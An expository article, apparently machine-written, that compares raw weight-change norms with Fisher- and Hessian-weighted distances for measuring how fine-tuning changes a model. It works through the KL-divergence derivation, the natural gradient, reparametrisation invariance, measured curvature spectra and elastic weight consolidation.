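# Fisher- and curvature-weighted distances as replacements for raw weight-change norms

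## What a weight-change norm measures and what Fisher information adds

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these values, and a large language model has billions of them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually for much less time, to adapt it to a new task or add facts to it. Researchers want to know how far the fine-tuned model is from the original, mostly because fine-tuning tends to damage abilities that the original had. This damage is usually called forgetting.

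The usual measure is a length. Subtract the old parameters $\theta$ from the new ones, and the result is the weight change $\Delta\theta$, a vector with one entry per parameter. Its raw norm is the ordinary Euclidean length:

$$\|\Delta\theta\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta\theta_i^2}$$

For a weight matrix, the same formula is called the Frobenius norm. It counts every parameter equally, whatever its role in the network. Fisher information, from statistics, and the Hessian, from calculus, can be used to count a change more heavily if it affects the model's outputs more.

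### The raw norm in use

People report the raw norm because it is easy to compute. Anyone with both sets of weights can get a single number using one subtraction and one square per parameter, without running either model or choosing any data.

The norm of a weight change means little without the scale of the weights. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a test of theories about merging several fine-tuned models into one, the released weights have a norm of 1427.2 and a fine-tune moved them by 6.34, which is under half a per cent. Papers therefore often divide the norm of the change by the norm of the weights. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), on models for Earth observation, uses the ratio $\|\Delta W\|/\|W\|$ for each weight matrix $W$, where a small value means that the matrix stayed near its starting point. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) computes the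 same ratio for each layer, to check whether another quantity was merely a proxy for the overall amount of parameter change. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead sums the undivided distance over the attention matrices of each layer and treats the total as the fine-tuning effort in that layer.

Inferring effort or damage from distance needs an argument, because the norm contains no information about what the moved weights do or where in the network they are. After the fine-tune in *Altair-Nidhogg*, 81 per cent of the entries in the embeddings (the table that turns pieces of text into vectors) were bit-for-bit identical to the released ones, compared with 2 per cent in the output head and 6 or 7 per cent in three layers between them. The norm also doesn't record direction. The same fine-tuned model is further from each of nine sister checkpoints (6.5 to 7.5) than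 from the weights it started from, so these fine-tunes moved in rather different directions. A small movement doesn't guarantee a small effect either. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in some training regimes a network's outputs can change while its parameters hardly move.

### The loss around the original weights

The loss, a function that scores the model's outputs, is used to connect a change in the weights with its effect. For a language model, it is the average negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. The texts in that average have to be chosen. For questions about forgetting, they are the reference data, meaning inputs on which the original model's behaviour should be preserved. *MIXSD* (2026), which proposes a way to teach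 a language model new facts with less damage to its other behaviour, defines forgetting as the increase in loss on such a reference distribution from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones.

If the weight change is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the new loss from quantities at the old weights:

$$L(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

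Here $g$ is the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes in each parameter, and the gradient term $g^\top\Delta\theta$ is the change in loss predicted by a straight-line extrapolation. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L/\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j$, and the Hessian term corrects that prediction for curvature. The expansion ignores terms of third order and above.

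At a minimum of the reference loss, the slope is zero in every direction and only the Hessian term remains. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026), which compares training with and without backpropagation, reduces forgetting to a quadratic of this kind that depends only on the displacement and the curvature of the old loss. The reduction holds as long as the displacement is small enough for the Taylor expansion to be accurate. It is also an idealisation for language models, because pretraining does not stop at an exact minimum and the reference data may differ from the pretraining data, so some of the gradient term may remain.

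The Hessian is difficult to use as the basis for a distance. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters it has almost $3 \times 10^{18}$ entries, too many to write out in practice. It can also give negative values, which a distance can't have, because away from a minimum the loss may curve downwards in some directions. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the curvature of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a standard text collection and found very large negative values. That estimate comes from ten iterations on sequences of 64 tokens, for a model whose training data are not public, and the paper calls its plot only indicative. Still, negative curvature in a finished model is reason enough to look for a matrix that never gives negative values.

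### Fisher, empirical Fisher and Gauss-Newton

Several such matrices are in common use, all of them approximations of the Hessian, as Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues explain in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025). Write $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model assigns to output $y$ on input $x$, and let there be $N$ reference inputs $x_n$. The Fisher information matrix is

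$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x_n)}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)^\top\right]$$

To estimate the Fisher information matrix, we take an input, sample an output from the model's own distribution instead of using the dataset's label, and compute the gradient of that output's log-probability with respect to all the parameters. We then multiply the gradient by its transpose, which gives a square matrix, and average these matrices over many samples.

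The empirical Fisher is the same average with the dataset's labels $y_n$ in place of the sampled ones:

$$\tilde F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)^\top$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix (in full, the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix) has a different origin. Split the computation in two: the network maps parameters to raw outputs, and the loss maps raw outputs to a number. Replace the network by its straight-line approximation, leave the loss alone, and take second derivatives of the combination. The result is

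$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n$$

where $J_n$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on $x_n$ with respect to the parameters, and $\Lambda_n$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs.

The Fisher and the Gauss-Newton matrix are often the same matrix. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, proves that they coincide when the loss is a negative log-probability and the network's outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential-family distribution. This condition covers squared error. It also covers cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, if the outputs are taken to be the scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, relies on this equality when it replaces the Hessian with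 the Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, note that if the output is taken to be the probability of the observed label instead of the pre-softmax scores, the Gauss-Newton formula yields the empirical Fisher, and the usual guarantee about approximating the Hessian no longer holds.

As for that guarantee, what $G$ leaves out of the Hessian is the curvature of the network itself:

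$$H = G + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\sum_m \frac{\partial L_n}{\partial f_m}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_m(x_n)$$

with $f_m$ the $m$-th output and $L_n$ the loss on example $n$. Each piece of the missing curvature carries a factor $\partial L_n/\partial f_m$, which is in effect the model's error on that output. Small errors therefore mean a good approximation, and Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap in terms of them. When the model fits every example perfectly, the gap closes. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) works at exactly such a minimum, where Fisher and Hessian coincide. Ordinary text does not permit a perfect fit, because several next words are usually possible. Fisher and Hessian can also agree because the model's probabilities match the true ones and the data are plentiful, in which case the errors average out without vanishing.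 A good language model is somewhere near that condition, on text like its training text, and how near is hard to say.

The empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ lacks a comparable justification as an approximation to the Hessian, and at a perfect fit it shrinks to zero while the Hessian generally does not. The terminology also varies across the literature. According to Kunstner and colleagues, statisticians call the matrix $F$ above the "empirical Fisher" because it averages over a sample of inputs, while some machine-learning papers call $\tilde F$ the "Fisher".

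### The weighted distance

The Fisher-weighted distance puts the Fisher matrix between two copies of the weight change:

$$Q = \Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta = \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta\theta_i\,\Delta\theta_j$$

If $F$ were the identity matrix, $Q$ would be the squared raw norm, with every direction weighted equally and no interaction between parameters. For a small weight change, $Q/2$ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A quadratic form like $Q$ is called a curvature-weighted distance, whether its matrix is the Fisher, the Hessian or an approximation of either.

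Substituting the definition of $F$ makes the meaning plainer:

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\Delta\theta\right)^2\right]$$

The bracket holds the amount by which the step shifts the log-probability of a sampled output, to first order, and $Q$ is the average of its square. An average of squares cannot be negative, which removes the trouble with the Hessian. It can be zero for a weight change that is not zero, so $Q$ is a distance only in a loose sense. (It is also on the scale of a squared length; to compare it with the raw norm one takes the root.)

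Eigenvectors and eigenvalues show which directions the weighting favours. An eigenvector of $F$ is a direction $v_k$ that the matrix only stretches, $Fv_k = \lambda_k v_k$, and the stretch factor $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors stand at right angles to one another and together span the whole weight space, so any weight change is a sum of steps of size $c_k$ along them. In those coordinates

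$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2 = \sum_k c_k^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q = \sum_k \lambda_k c_k^2$$

The raw norm and the Fisher-weighted distance both add up the squared weight changes along the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix. The weighted distance first multiplies each squared change by the corresponding eigenvalue, so changes along important directions, meaning those with large eigenvalues, count more.

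Suppose a model has only two parameters and $F = \mathrm{diag}(100,\ 0.01)$, so the eigenvectors of $F$ are the parameter axes. A step of $(0.1,\ 0)$ has norm 0.1 and a predicted KL divergence of $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$. A step of $(0,\ 1)$ has norm 1 and a predicted divergence of $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 1^2 = 0.005$. The second step is ten times larger in raw norm but has a hundredth of the predicted effect on the outputs. Reaching a predicted divergence of 0.5 along the second axis would take a step of length 10, and the quadratic formula might well be inaccurate over that distance.

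Eigenvalues in real networks are more spread out than in this example. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) measured the Hessian of a ten-class classifier and found eight eigenvalues between 20.5 and 828.6, well above a bulk whose median was 0.0134. The ratio of the largest to the median is about 62,000, against 10,000 in the two-parameter case, so the quadratic formula gives the same value for a step along the sharpest direction as for one about 250 times longer along a typical direction. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) derives a similar pattern for the Fisher of wide networks with random weights, in which a few eigenvalues are very large and the rest are far smaller. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) attributes the pattern in trained models, a large bulk near zero and a few outliers, to a nearby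 configuration with much more symmetry. The spread matters because if all eigenvalues were roughly equal, the weighted distance and the squared raw norm would rank weight changes alike.

A direction with a small eigenvalue can still matter, though. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that low-eigenvalue subspaces encode data a network had to memorise, such as images with false labels. Moving the weights along those directions changes the network's output little on average over the samples used to compute the Fisher, but a lot on a few particular samples.

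Since $Q$ grows with the length of the step as well as with its direction, *MIXSD* separates the two by means of a Fisher alignment ratio:

$$R = \frac{\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta\,/\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(F)/d}$$

The denominator is the average diagonal entry of $F$ over $d$ parameters, which is also the average curvature over random directions. An $R$ above 1 means the change lies disproportionately along important directions. In the two-parameter example, $R$ is 2 for the short step and 0.0002 for the long one. Doubling a weight change quadruples $Q$ but leaves $R$ unchanged, so a finding about $R$ concerns only direction and does not by itself establish that $Q$ predicts anything.

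### Where opinions divide

One view is that reports of weight change should weight it by curvature. The two-parameter example gives the basic argument for this, and *MIXSD* reports that $R$ correlated with forgetting more strongly than the squared raw norm did in fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes. That experiment approximated $F$ in two ways, by using the empirical Fisher and by keeping only its diagonal.

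This gap between formula and practice is one argument for the raw norm, which requires no approximation or choice of reference data. Two laboratories with the same pair of models will therefore get the same number. The raw norm doesn't measure how much the outputs changed, but a user who only wants to know how far the weights moved may not need that.

Another view is that one should measure the change in outputs directly, by running both models on chosen inputs, rather than measure the change in weights, Fisher-weighted or not. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) takes this approach and reports that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. A quadratic fit explains 96 per cent of the variance in a toy network and 71 per cent in language models. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between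 a similar divergence and forgetting, and cases where more divergence did not bring more forgetting.

Whether weighted distances should replace the raw norm depends mostly on four questions. The first is how much of their advantage survives when interactions between parameters are ignored. The full Fisher matrix, like the Hessian, is too large to work with, so users commonly keep only its diagonal, which gives one importance value per parameter. The second is which inputs and labels should define importance, since importance is always measured on some data, and the memorisation experiments found that the eigenvectors shift with the samples. The third is whether the quadratic formula, which describes small steps, still holds for fine-tuning, where the task determines the step size. The fourth is whether weighted distances, as computed in practice, predict the damage from fine-tuning any better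 than the raw norm does, which has to be tested empirically.

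## The case for weighting weight changes by curvature

The argument for curvature weighting starts from the observation that weights matter only through the function they compute. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) write in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the purpose of controlling a step in parameter space is to control the change in the model's behaviour, not the parameters themselves. On this view, a measure of weight change should measure the change in behaviour. Amari used the same idea in 1998 to develop natural gradient descent, an optimisation method that Martens later examined critically for neural networks. The method measures the distance between two settings of the weights by the KL divergence between their output distributions, and uses the Fisher matrix to express that divergence in terms of the weights.

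### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

Take one input, write $p_\theta(y)$ for the original model's probability of output $y$, and change the weights by a small $\Delta\theta$. The KL divergence is the average difference in log-probability over outputs drawn from the original model:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(y) - \log p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y)\right]$$

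Expand the second logarithm around $\theta$, writing $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)$ for its gradient:

$$\log p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y) \approx \log p_\theta(y) + s(y)^\top\Delta\theta + \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top\,\nabla^2_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\,\Delta\theta$$

The terms $\log p_\theta(y)$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[s]^\top\Delta\theta - \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla^2_\theta\log p_\theta\right]\Delta\theta$$

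The first-order term is zero. Since $s = \nabla p_\theta / p_\theta$, the probabilities in the average cancel the denominators:

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Probabilities sum to one, so a step that raises some of them must lower others. To first order, the resulting changes in log-probability average to zero under the model's own distribution.

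For the second-order term, differentiate $s$ once more:

$$\nabla^2\log p_\theta = \frac{\nabla^2 p_\theta}{p_\theta} - s\,s^\top$$

The first part averages to $\nabla^2 1 = 0$, by the same cancellation. The second part averages to $-\mathbb{E}[s\,s^\top]$, which is minus the Fisher matrix for this input. The two minus signs cancel, and averaging over all the reference inputs gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

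KL divergence is not symmetric, but Martens points out that swapping the two models leaves this second-order term unchanged, so their order makes little difference for small steps.

The loss keeps its first-order term unless the weights are at a stationary point, because only there is the average of $s$ over the labels in the data zero. The KL divergence from the original model has no first-order term, because it is at its minimum when $\Delta\theta = 0$, however good or bad that model is.

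The Fisher-weighted distance measures how much a model's outputs change, and that change may be an improvement. Suppose a one-parameter model predicts heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and currently has $\theta=0$, so it predicts 50 per cent, while the real coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The Fisher information is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, so a step of 0.2 in either direction has a predicted KL divergence of $\tfrac12\times0.25\times0.2^2=0.005$. But the loss falls by 0.055 if the step is upwards and rises by 0.065 if it is downwards. The distance measures damage if the original model's own outputs serve as the reference labels, because the original weights then minimise the loss and the rise in loss equals the KL divergence.

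### Natural gradient and trust regions

Ordinary gradient descent already involves a choice of distance. Steepest descent means taking the step that lowers the loss most among all steps of a given size, and the answer depends on how one measures size. With Euclidean length, the best step points along $-g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss in training. Amari's method gives each step $d$ a KL budget $\varepsilon$ instead:

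$$\min_d\; g^\top d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,d^\top F\,d \le \varepsilon$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $g + \mu F d = 0$, so $d = -\tfrac1\mu F^{-1}g$ for some positive multiplier $\mu$. Choosing $\mu$ to spend the whole budget gives

$$d = -\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g$$

The vector $F^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient. Its component along each eigenvector of $F$ is the ordinary gradient's component divided by the eigenvalue, so the step is shorter in directions where outputs are more sensitive.

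Suppose the earlier two-parameter model, with $F = \mathrm{diag}(100,\ 0.01)$, has a gradient of $(1,1)$ and a KL budget of 0.005. A step along the ordinary gradient can then move each parameter by only 0.01, for a predicted fall in loss of 0.02. The natural-gradient step moves the parameters by 0.0001 and 1.0, for a predicted fall of 1.0, which is fifty times as much for the same change in outputs.

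The same distance can define a trust region, which limits how far an optimiser may move while relying on a local approximation. In *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) train one model on a sequence of tasks and fix the Fisher norm $\sqrt{d^\top F d}$ of every step at a constant $\eta$. Each step then changes the model's predictions on the new task's data by a KL divergence of about $\eta^2/2$. A projection that uses a second Fisher matrix, from the earlier tasks, removes the part of the gradient likely to interfere with them. Garg and colleagues report that an earlier method, which projected in Euclidean space and then applied the Fisher, had performed worse than projection without the Fisher. They conclude that the projection has to use the Fisher geometry. Their tests use a diagonal Fisher on small image benchmarks,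 so they support the full matrix only indirectly.

Martens is sceptical of part of this story. The KL interpretation, he notes, gives no obvious reason why a natural-gradient step should make more progress on the training loss than an ordinary one with a well-chosen step size. He prefers to see the method as an approximate second-order method, which minimises a local quadratic model of the loss

$$M(d) = h + g^\top d + \tfrac12\,d^\top B\,d$$

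where $h$ is the current loss and $B$ a curvature matrix. Natural gradient descent sets $B=F$. Gradient descent sets $B=\beta I$, which assumes the same curvature $\beta$ in every direction. If $\beta$ is the largest curvature the loss has anywhere, this model never predicts a fall where the loss would really rise, but it overestimates the curvature in almost every direction.

If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$, then the predicted KL divergence, $Q/2$, is at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$. A small enough raw norm therefore guarantees a small predicted effect, but a large raw norm implies little about the effect, because the predicted divergence reaches this bound only when the step is along the most sensitive direction.

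In practice, users of the natural gradient rarely rely on $F$ alone. Where $F$ has very small eigenvalues, $F^{-1}g$ can be enormous, and the quadratic approximation fails long before the end of such a step. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $F$ by $F+\lambda I$ for some positive constant $\lambda$. The penalty on a step becomes

$$\tfrac12\,d^\top F\,d + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|d\|^2$$

so the squared raw norm comes back as a second term. Martens reports that damping of this kind was crucial to making second-order methods work well. That is some evidence for a mixture of the two distances, at least when steps are long.

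Amari also proved that after $k$ training examples, the error in the natural-gradient estimate of the weights has covariance close to $F^{-1}/k$, the smallest that any unbiased estimator can reach. This result, often cited in support of the method, gives the Fisher-weighted distance a statistical meaning. Data determine the weights more precisely along directions where $F$ has larger eigenvalues, so $Q$ measures a weight change in units of statistical uncertainty. The result is a weaker argument for the optimiser. Martens points out that the proof assumes convergence to the global optimum and a Fisher matrix from the whole training distribution, and that ordinary stochastic gradient descent reaches the same asymptotic speed if one averages its iterates.

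### Invariance under reparametrisation

The raw norm also depends on the model's parametrisation. A reparametrisation replaces $\theta$ with new parameters $\phi=\phi(\theta)$ through a smooth invertible map, without changing any prediction. A common example is storing a variance as its logarithm.

Let $J=\partial\phi/\partial\theta$ be the matrix of derivatives of the map. A very small step $\Delta\theta$ becomes $\Delta\phi = J\Delta\theta$, and the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta\log p = J^\top\nabla_\phi\log p$. Substituting this into the definition of the Fisher matrix gives $F_\theta = J^\top F_\phi J$. Therefore

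$$\Delta\phi^\top F_\phi\,\Delta\phi = \Delta\theta^\top J^\top F_\phi J\,\Delta\theta = \Delta\theta^\top F_\theta\,\Delta\theta$$

For infinitesimal steps, the Fisher-weighted distance is the same in both coordinate systems. For longer steps, it is only approximately the same if the map between them is nonlinear. The squared raw norm becomes $\Delta\theta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta\theta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the map. This equals the old value for every step only if $J$ preserves lengths.

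Dinh and colleagues describe a case that involves no change of coordinates. A rectifier (ReLU), a common building block of networks, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. Multiplying the weights before it by $\alpha$ and dividing the weights after it by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Suppose a network has one weight on each side, both equal to 1. One fine-tune adds 0.1 to the first weight and another adds 0.1 to the second. Both increase the outputs by a tenth, and their raw norms are equal. After rescaling by $\alpha=10$, the weights are 10 and 0.1, and the same two changes in the function require adding 1 to the first weight or 0.01 to the second. The raw norms now differ by a factor of 100, but the Fisher-weighted distances remain equal to each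 other and to their old values.

Dividing the norm of each matrix's change by the norm of the matrix fixes this example, since both relative changes are then a tenth. It doesn't fix the problem in general, because the same rescaling works for each neuron separately, and using different factors for different neurons in a layer changes the ratio for the whole matrix.

Dinh and colleagues used the rescaling to challenge the hypothesis that minima with low curvature generalise better. They showed that the rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large without changing the function. This is a reason not to treat eigenvalues on their own as a property of a model, but it doesn't apply to $\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$, because the rescaling changes the step and the Hessian by compensating factors.

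For a curved map, the Hessian does have a problem. Its transformation rule contains an extra term:

$$H_\phi = K^\top H_\theta K + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\,\nabla^2_\phi\,\theta_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad K=\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\phi}$$

That term has the slope of the loss as a factor, so it vanishes at a stationary point. Elsewhere the Hessian-weighted distance depends on the coordinates, and changing them can even change its sign. For example, the loss $L=\theta$ has zero curvature in $\theta$, but its second derivative in $\phi$ is 2 if $\theta=\phi^2$ and negative if $\theta=\log\phi$. Pretraining does not end exactly at a stationary point, so this dependence is a reason to prefer the Fisher or Gauss-Newton matrix, both of which contain only first derivatives of the network. It is not a reason to prefer the Fisher to the empirical Fisher, which Martens shows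 has the same approximate invariance.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, think that people make too much of invariance. Any positive-definite matrix defines an invariant distance if it is transformed along with the coordinates. This includes the identity matrix behind the raw norm, which becomes $J^{-\top}J^{-1}$. The raw norm varies only because people use the identity again in each new coordinate system. Standard software conveniently transforms the Fisher matrix correctly and automatically, but the Fisher is not the only matrix with that property. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that invariance should not decide the choice of distance.

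This objection seems right for fine-tunes of one checkpoint, because they share a coordinate system in which the raw norm is well defined. Invariance matters more when comparing models whose layers have different scales. The main argument for the Fisher therefore has to be its link to KL divergence, which the identity matrix lacks.

Kristiadi and colleagues also note that the Fisher matrix is singular in networks with more parameters than the data can determine, so some non-zero steps have length zero. The rectifier rescaling is an example. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the general case, in which weight space divides into sets of networks that make identical predictions on the data, and these sets are usually curved surfaces. Giving a small step along such a surface zero length is correct if the distance is meant to measure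 change in behaviour. However, some optimisers need to invert $F$, which is impossible when it is singular. Damping makes $F$ invertible but breaks the exact correspondence with KL divergence.

### Measured spectra

The value of weighting depends on how uneven the Hessian's eigenvalues are. The Hessian of a large network is too big to write out, but software can multiply it by any vector with about as much computation as a few gradients take. The Lanczos algorithm uses these products to estimate the eigenvalues. It starts from a random vector, multiplies by the Hessian $m$ times, and builds an $m\times m$ matrix whose eigenvalues each represent a group of the Hessian's eigenvalues. More multiplications resolve smaller eigenvalues.

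*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) extended such estimates to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Studies from that period found roughly as many outliers above the bulk as there were classes. The ten-class network in *Hessian Surgery* roughly fits this pattern, with eight outliers where theory predicts nine. However, its eigenvalues come from a single run of ten multiplications, so the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the bulk is approximate.

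A language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token in its vocabulary. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They then ran Lanczos with 1,200 multiplications on 10 million tokens, which resolves eigenvalues down to about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. In runs with small and medium batches, the spectrum splits at a rank close to the vocabulary size. The eigenvectors above the split lie mostly in the unembedding layer, which converts the network's internal state into scores for each token. The eigenvectors below the split are spread across layer types roughly in proportion to each type's number of parameters.

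The tail follows a power law. If $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th largest eigenvalue, then $\lambda_i \propto i^{-0.96}$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher for this loss, and $\lambda_i \propto i^{-0.65}$ for the Hessian. With the first exponent, the ten-millionth eigenvalue is about an eightieth of the hundred-thousandth. The exponent barely changed when Meterez and colleagues varied the batch size or rescaled the parameters by the factors that Adam, the usual optimiser, applies to them. This stability is reassuring because eigenvalues depend on coordinates, and even the "raw" matrices in this experiment include a learning-rate factor for each layer.

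So for this language model, a few eigenvalues are large, but the small ones are too numerous to ignore. With an exponent close to 1, every tenfold range of ranks in the tail adds about the same amount to the sum of the eigenvalues. Individual tail directions matter little, but a weight change spread over millions of them can still affect the outputs, and a distance that kept only the top eigenvectors would miss that change.

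Measurements on larger models are cruder. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* estimates Hessian products from the difference between two gradients at nearby weights. For Pythia-160M, a small model with public training data, isolated outlier eigenvalues appear only if the two sets of weights are a suitable distance apart. At other distances, the spectrum resembles that of a random matrix. At suitable distances, using thirty times as much training text made little difference. *HessFormer* (2025) did find that sample size mattered. Negative eigenvalues of Pythia's Hessian disappeared with a larger sample of its training text but persisted on text from another source. Some of the negative curvature in published spectra may therefore come from small samples or from testing a model on text it wasn't trained on.

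*FishBack* (2026) measured a Fisher matrix directly, but for a model's internal activations, not its weights. It reports an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the total sensitivity. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the effective rank is about 130 (17 per cent of the dimensions) in a late layer and 18 (2.4 per cent) in an early one. In models with 8 billion parameters it is near 0.1 per cent, but the calculation kept only 50 directions, which limited the result to at most 1.2 per cent. The weights affect the outputs through these activations, so uneven sensitivity in the activations is indirect evidence of uneven sensitivity in the weights.

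For weighting to make a difference, the spectrum must be uneven and the weight changes must not point in random directions. If fine-tuning moved the weights randomly, each step would average over a huge number of eigenvectors, the alignment ratio $R$ would usually be close to 1, and $Q$ would rank weight changes much as the squared raw norm does. But Meterez and colleagues found that, in Adam's rescaled coordinates, the squared component of the gradient along a Gauss-Newton eigenvector at the end of pretraining is nearly proportional to the eigenvalue, so a step along that gradient strongly favours important directions. That gradient came from the model's own training text, while a fine-tuning gradient comes from different text. If the fine-tuning gradient's alignment with the important directions varies from task to task, two fine-tunes with the same raw norm can have very different Fisher-weighted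 distances.

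## Elastic weight consolidation and Fisher merging as uses of the weighted distance

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and Fisher merging are two established methods that use the Fisher-weighted distance. EWC trains a network on a new task while penalising its distance from the weights that solved an old one. Fisher merging combines several fine-tuned models by finding the weights whose summed distance to all of them is smallest. Replacing the Fisher matrix with the identity turns EWC into an ordinary L2 penalty and Fisher merging into plain averaging, so each method can be compared with a raw-norm version. If Fisher weighting brought no benefit in these methods, it would be hard to justify using it to measure weight change, even though neither method was designed for measurement.

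### The EWC penalty as an approximate posterior

EWC comes from DeepMind, where Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted one network to learn a sequence of tasks without keeping the old data. Their derivation is Bayesian. Instead of asking for the single best setting of the weights, it asks how probable each setting is given the data, which is called the posterior. For data $D_A$ from an old task and $D_B$ from a new one, Bayes' rule gives

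$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B) = -\log p(D_B\mid\theta) - \log p(\theta\mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the loss on task B, summed over its examples. The second is the posterior after task A, which contains everything that the old data imply about the weights. For a neural network it is intractable, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Training on task A ended at weights $\theta_A$, where the slope of $-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)$ is zero if training converged. The Taylor expansion therefore starts with the curvature:

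$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A) \approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_A)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_A) + \text{constant}$$

This is the negative log of a Gaussian with mean $\theta_A$ and inverse covariance $H$. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, $H$ is roughly $N_A F$ plus a contribution from the prior, where $N_A$ is the number of examples in task A. EWC drops the prior, keeps only the diagonal entries $F_i$ and replaces $N_A$ with an adjustable strength $\lambda$. Training on task B then minimises

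$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i})^2$$

The sum is the diagonal version of $Q$ for the weight change since task A.

The earlier two-parameter model, with $F=\mathrm{diag}(100,\ 0.01)$, shows how EWC differs from an L2 penalty. Training starts at $(0,0)$, and the new task has the loss $\tfrac12\|\theta-(1,1)\|^2$, whose gradient there is the same for both parameters. EWC with $\lambda=1$ ends at about $(0.01,\ 0.99)$. The new loss falls from 1 to 0.49, and the predicted divergence on the old task is 0.01. An L2 penalty shrinks both movements by the same factor, so it reaches the same new loss only when both parameters are at 0.30, where the predicted divergence is 4.5.

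Half of the new task's loss remains in this example because removing it would mean moving the parameter that the old task depends on. EWC cannot resolve this kind of conflict. Its advantage depends on the new task having a solution that mostly uses parameters unimportant to the old task, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect in networks with many more parameters than a task needs. The review *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring* (2026), citing an earlier empirical comparison, reports that penalties of this type need careful tuning and break down as tasks become less aligned.

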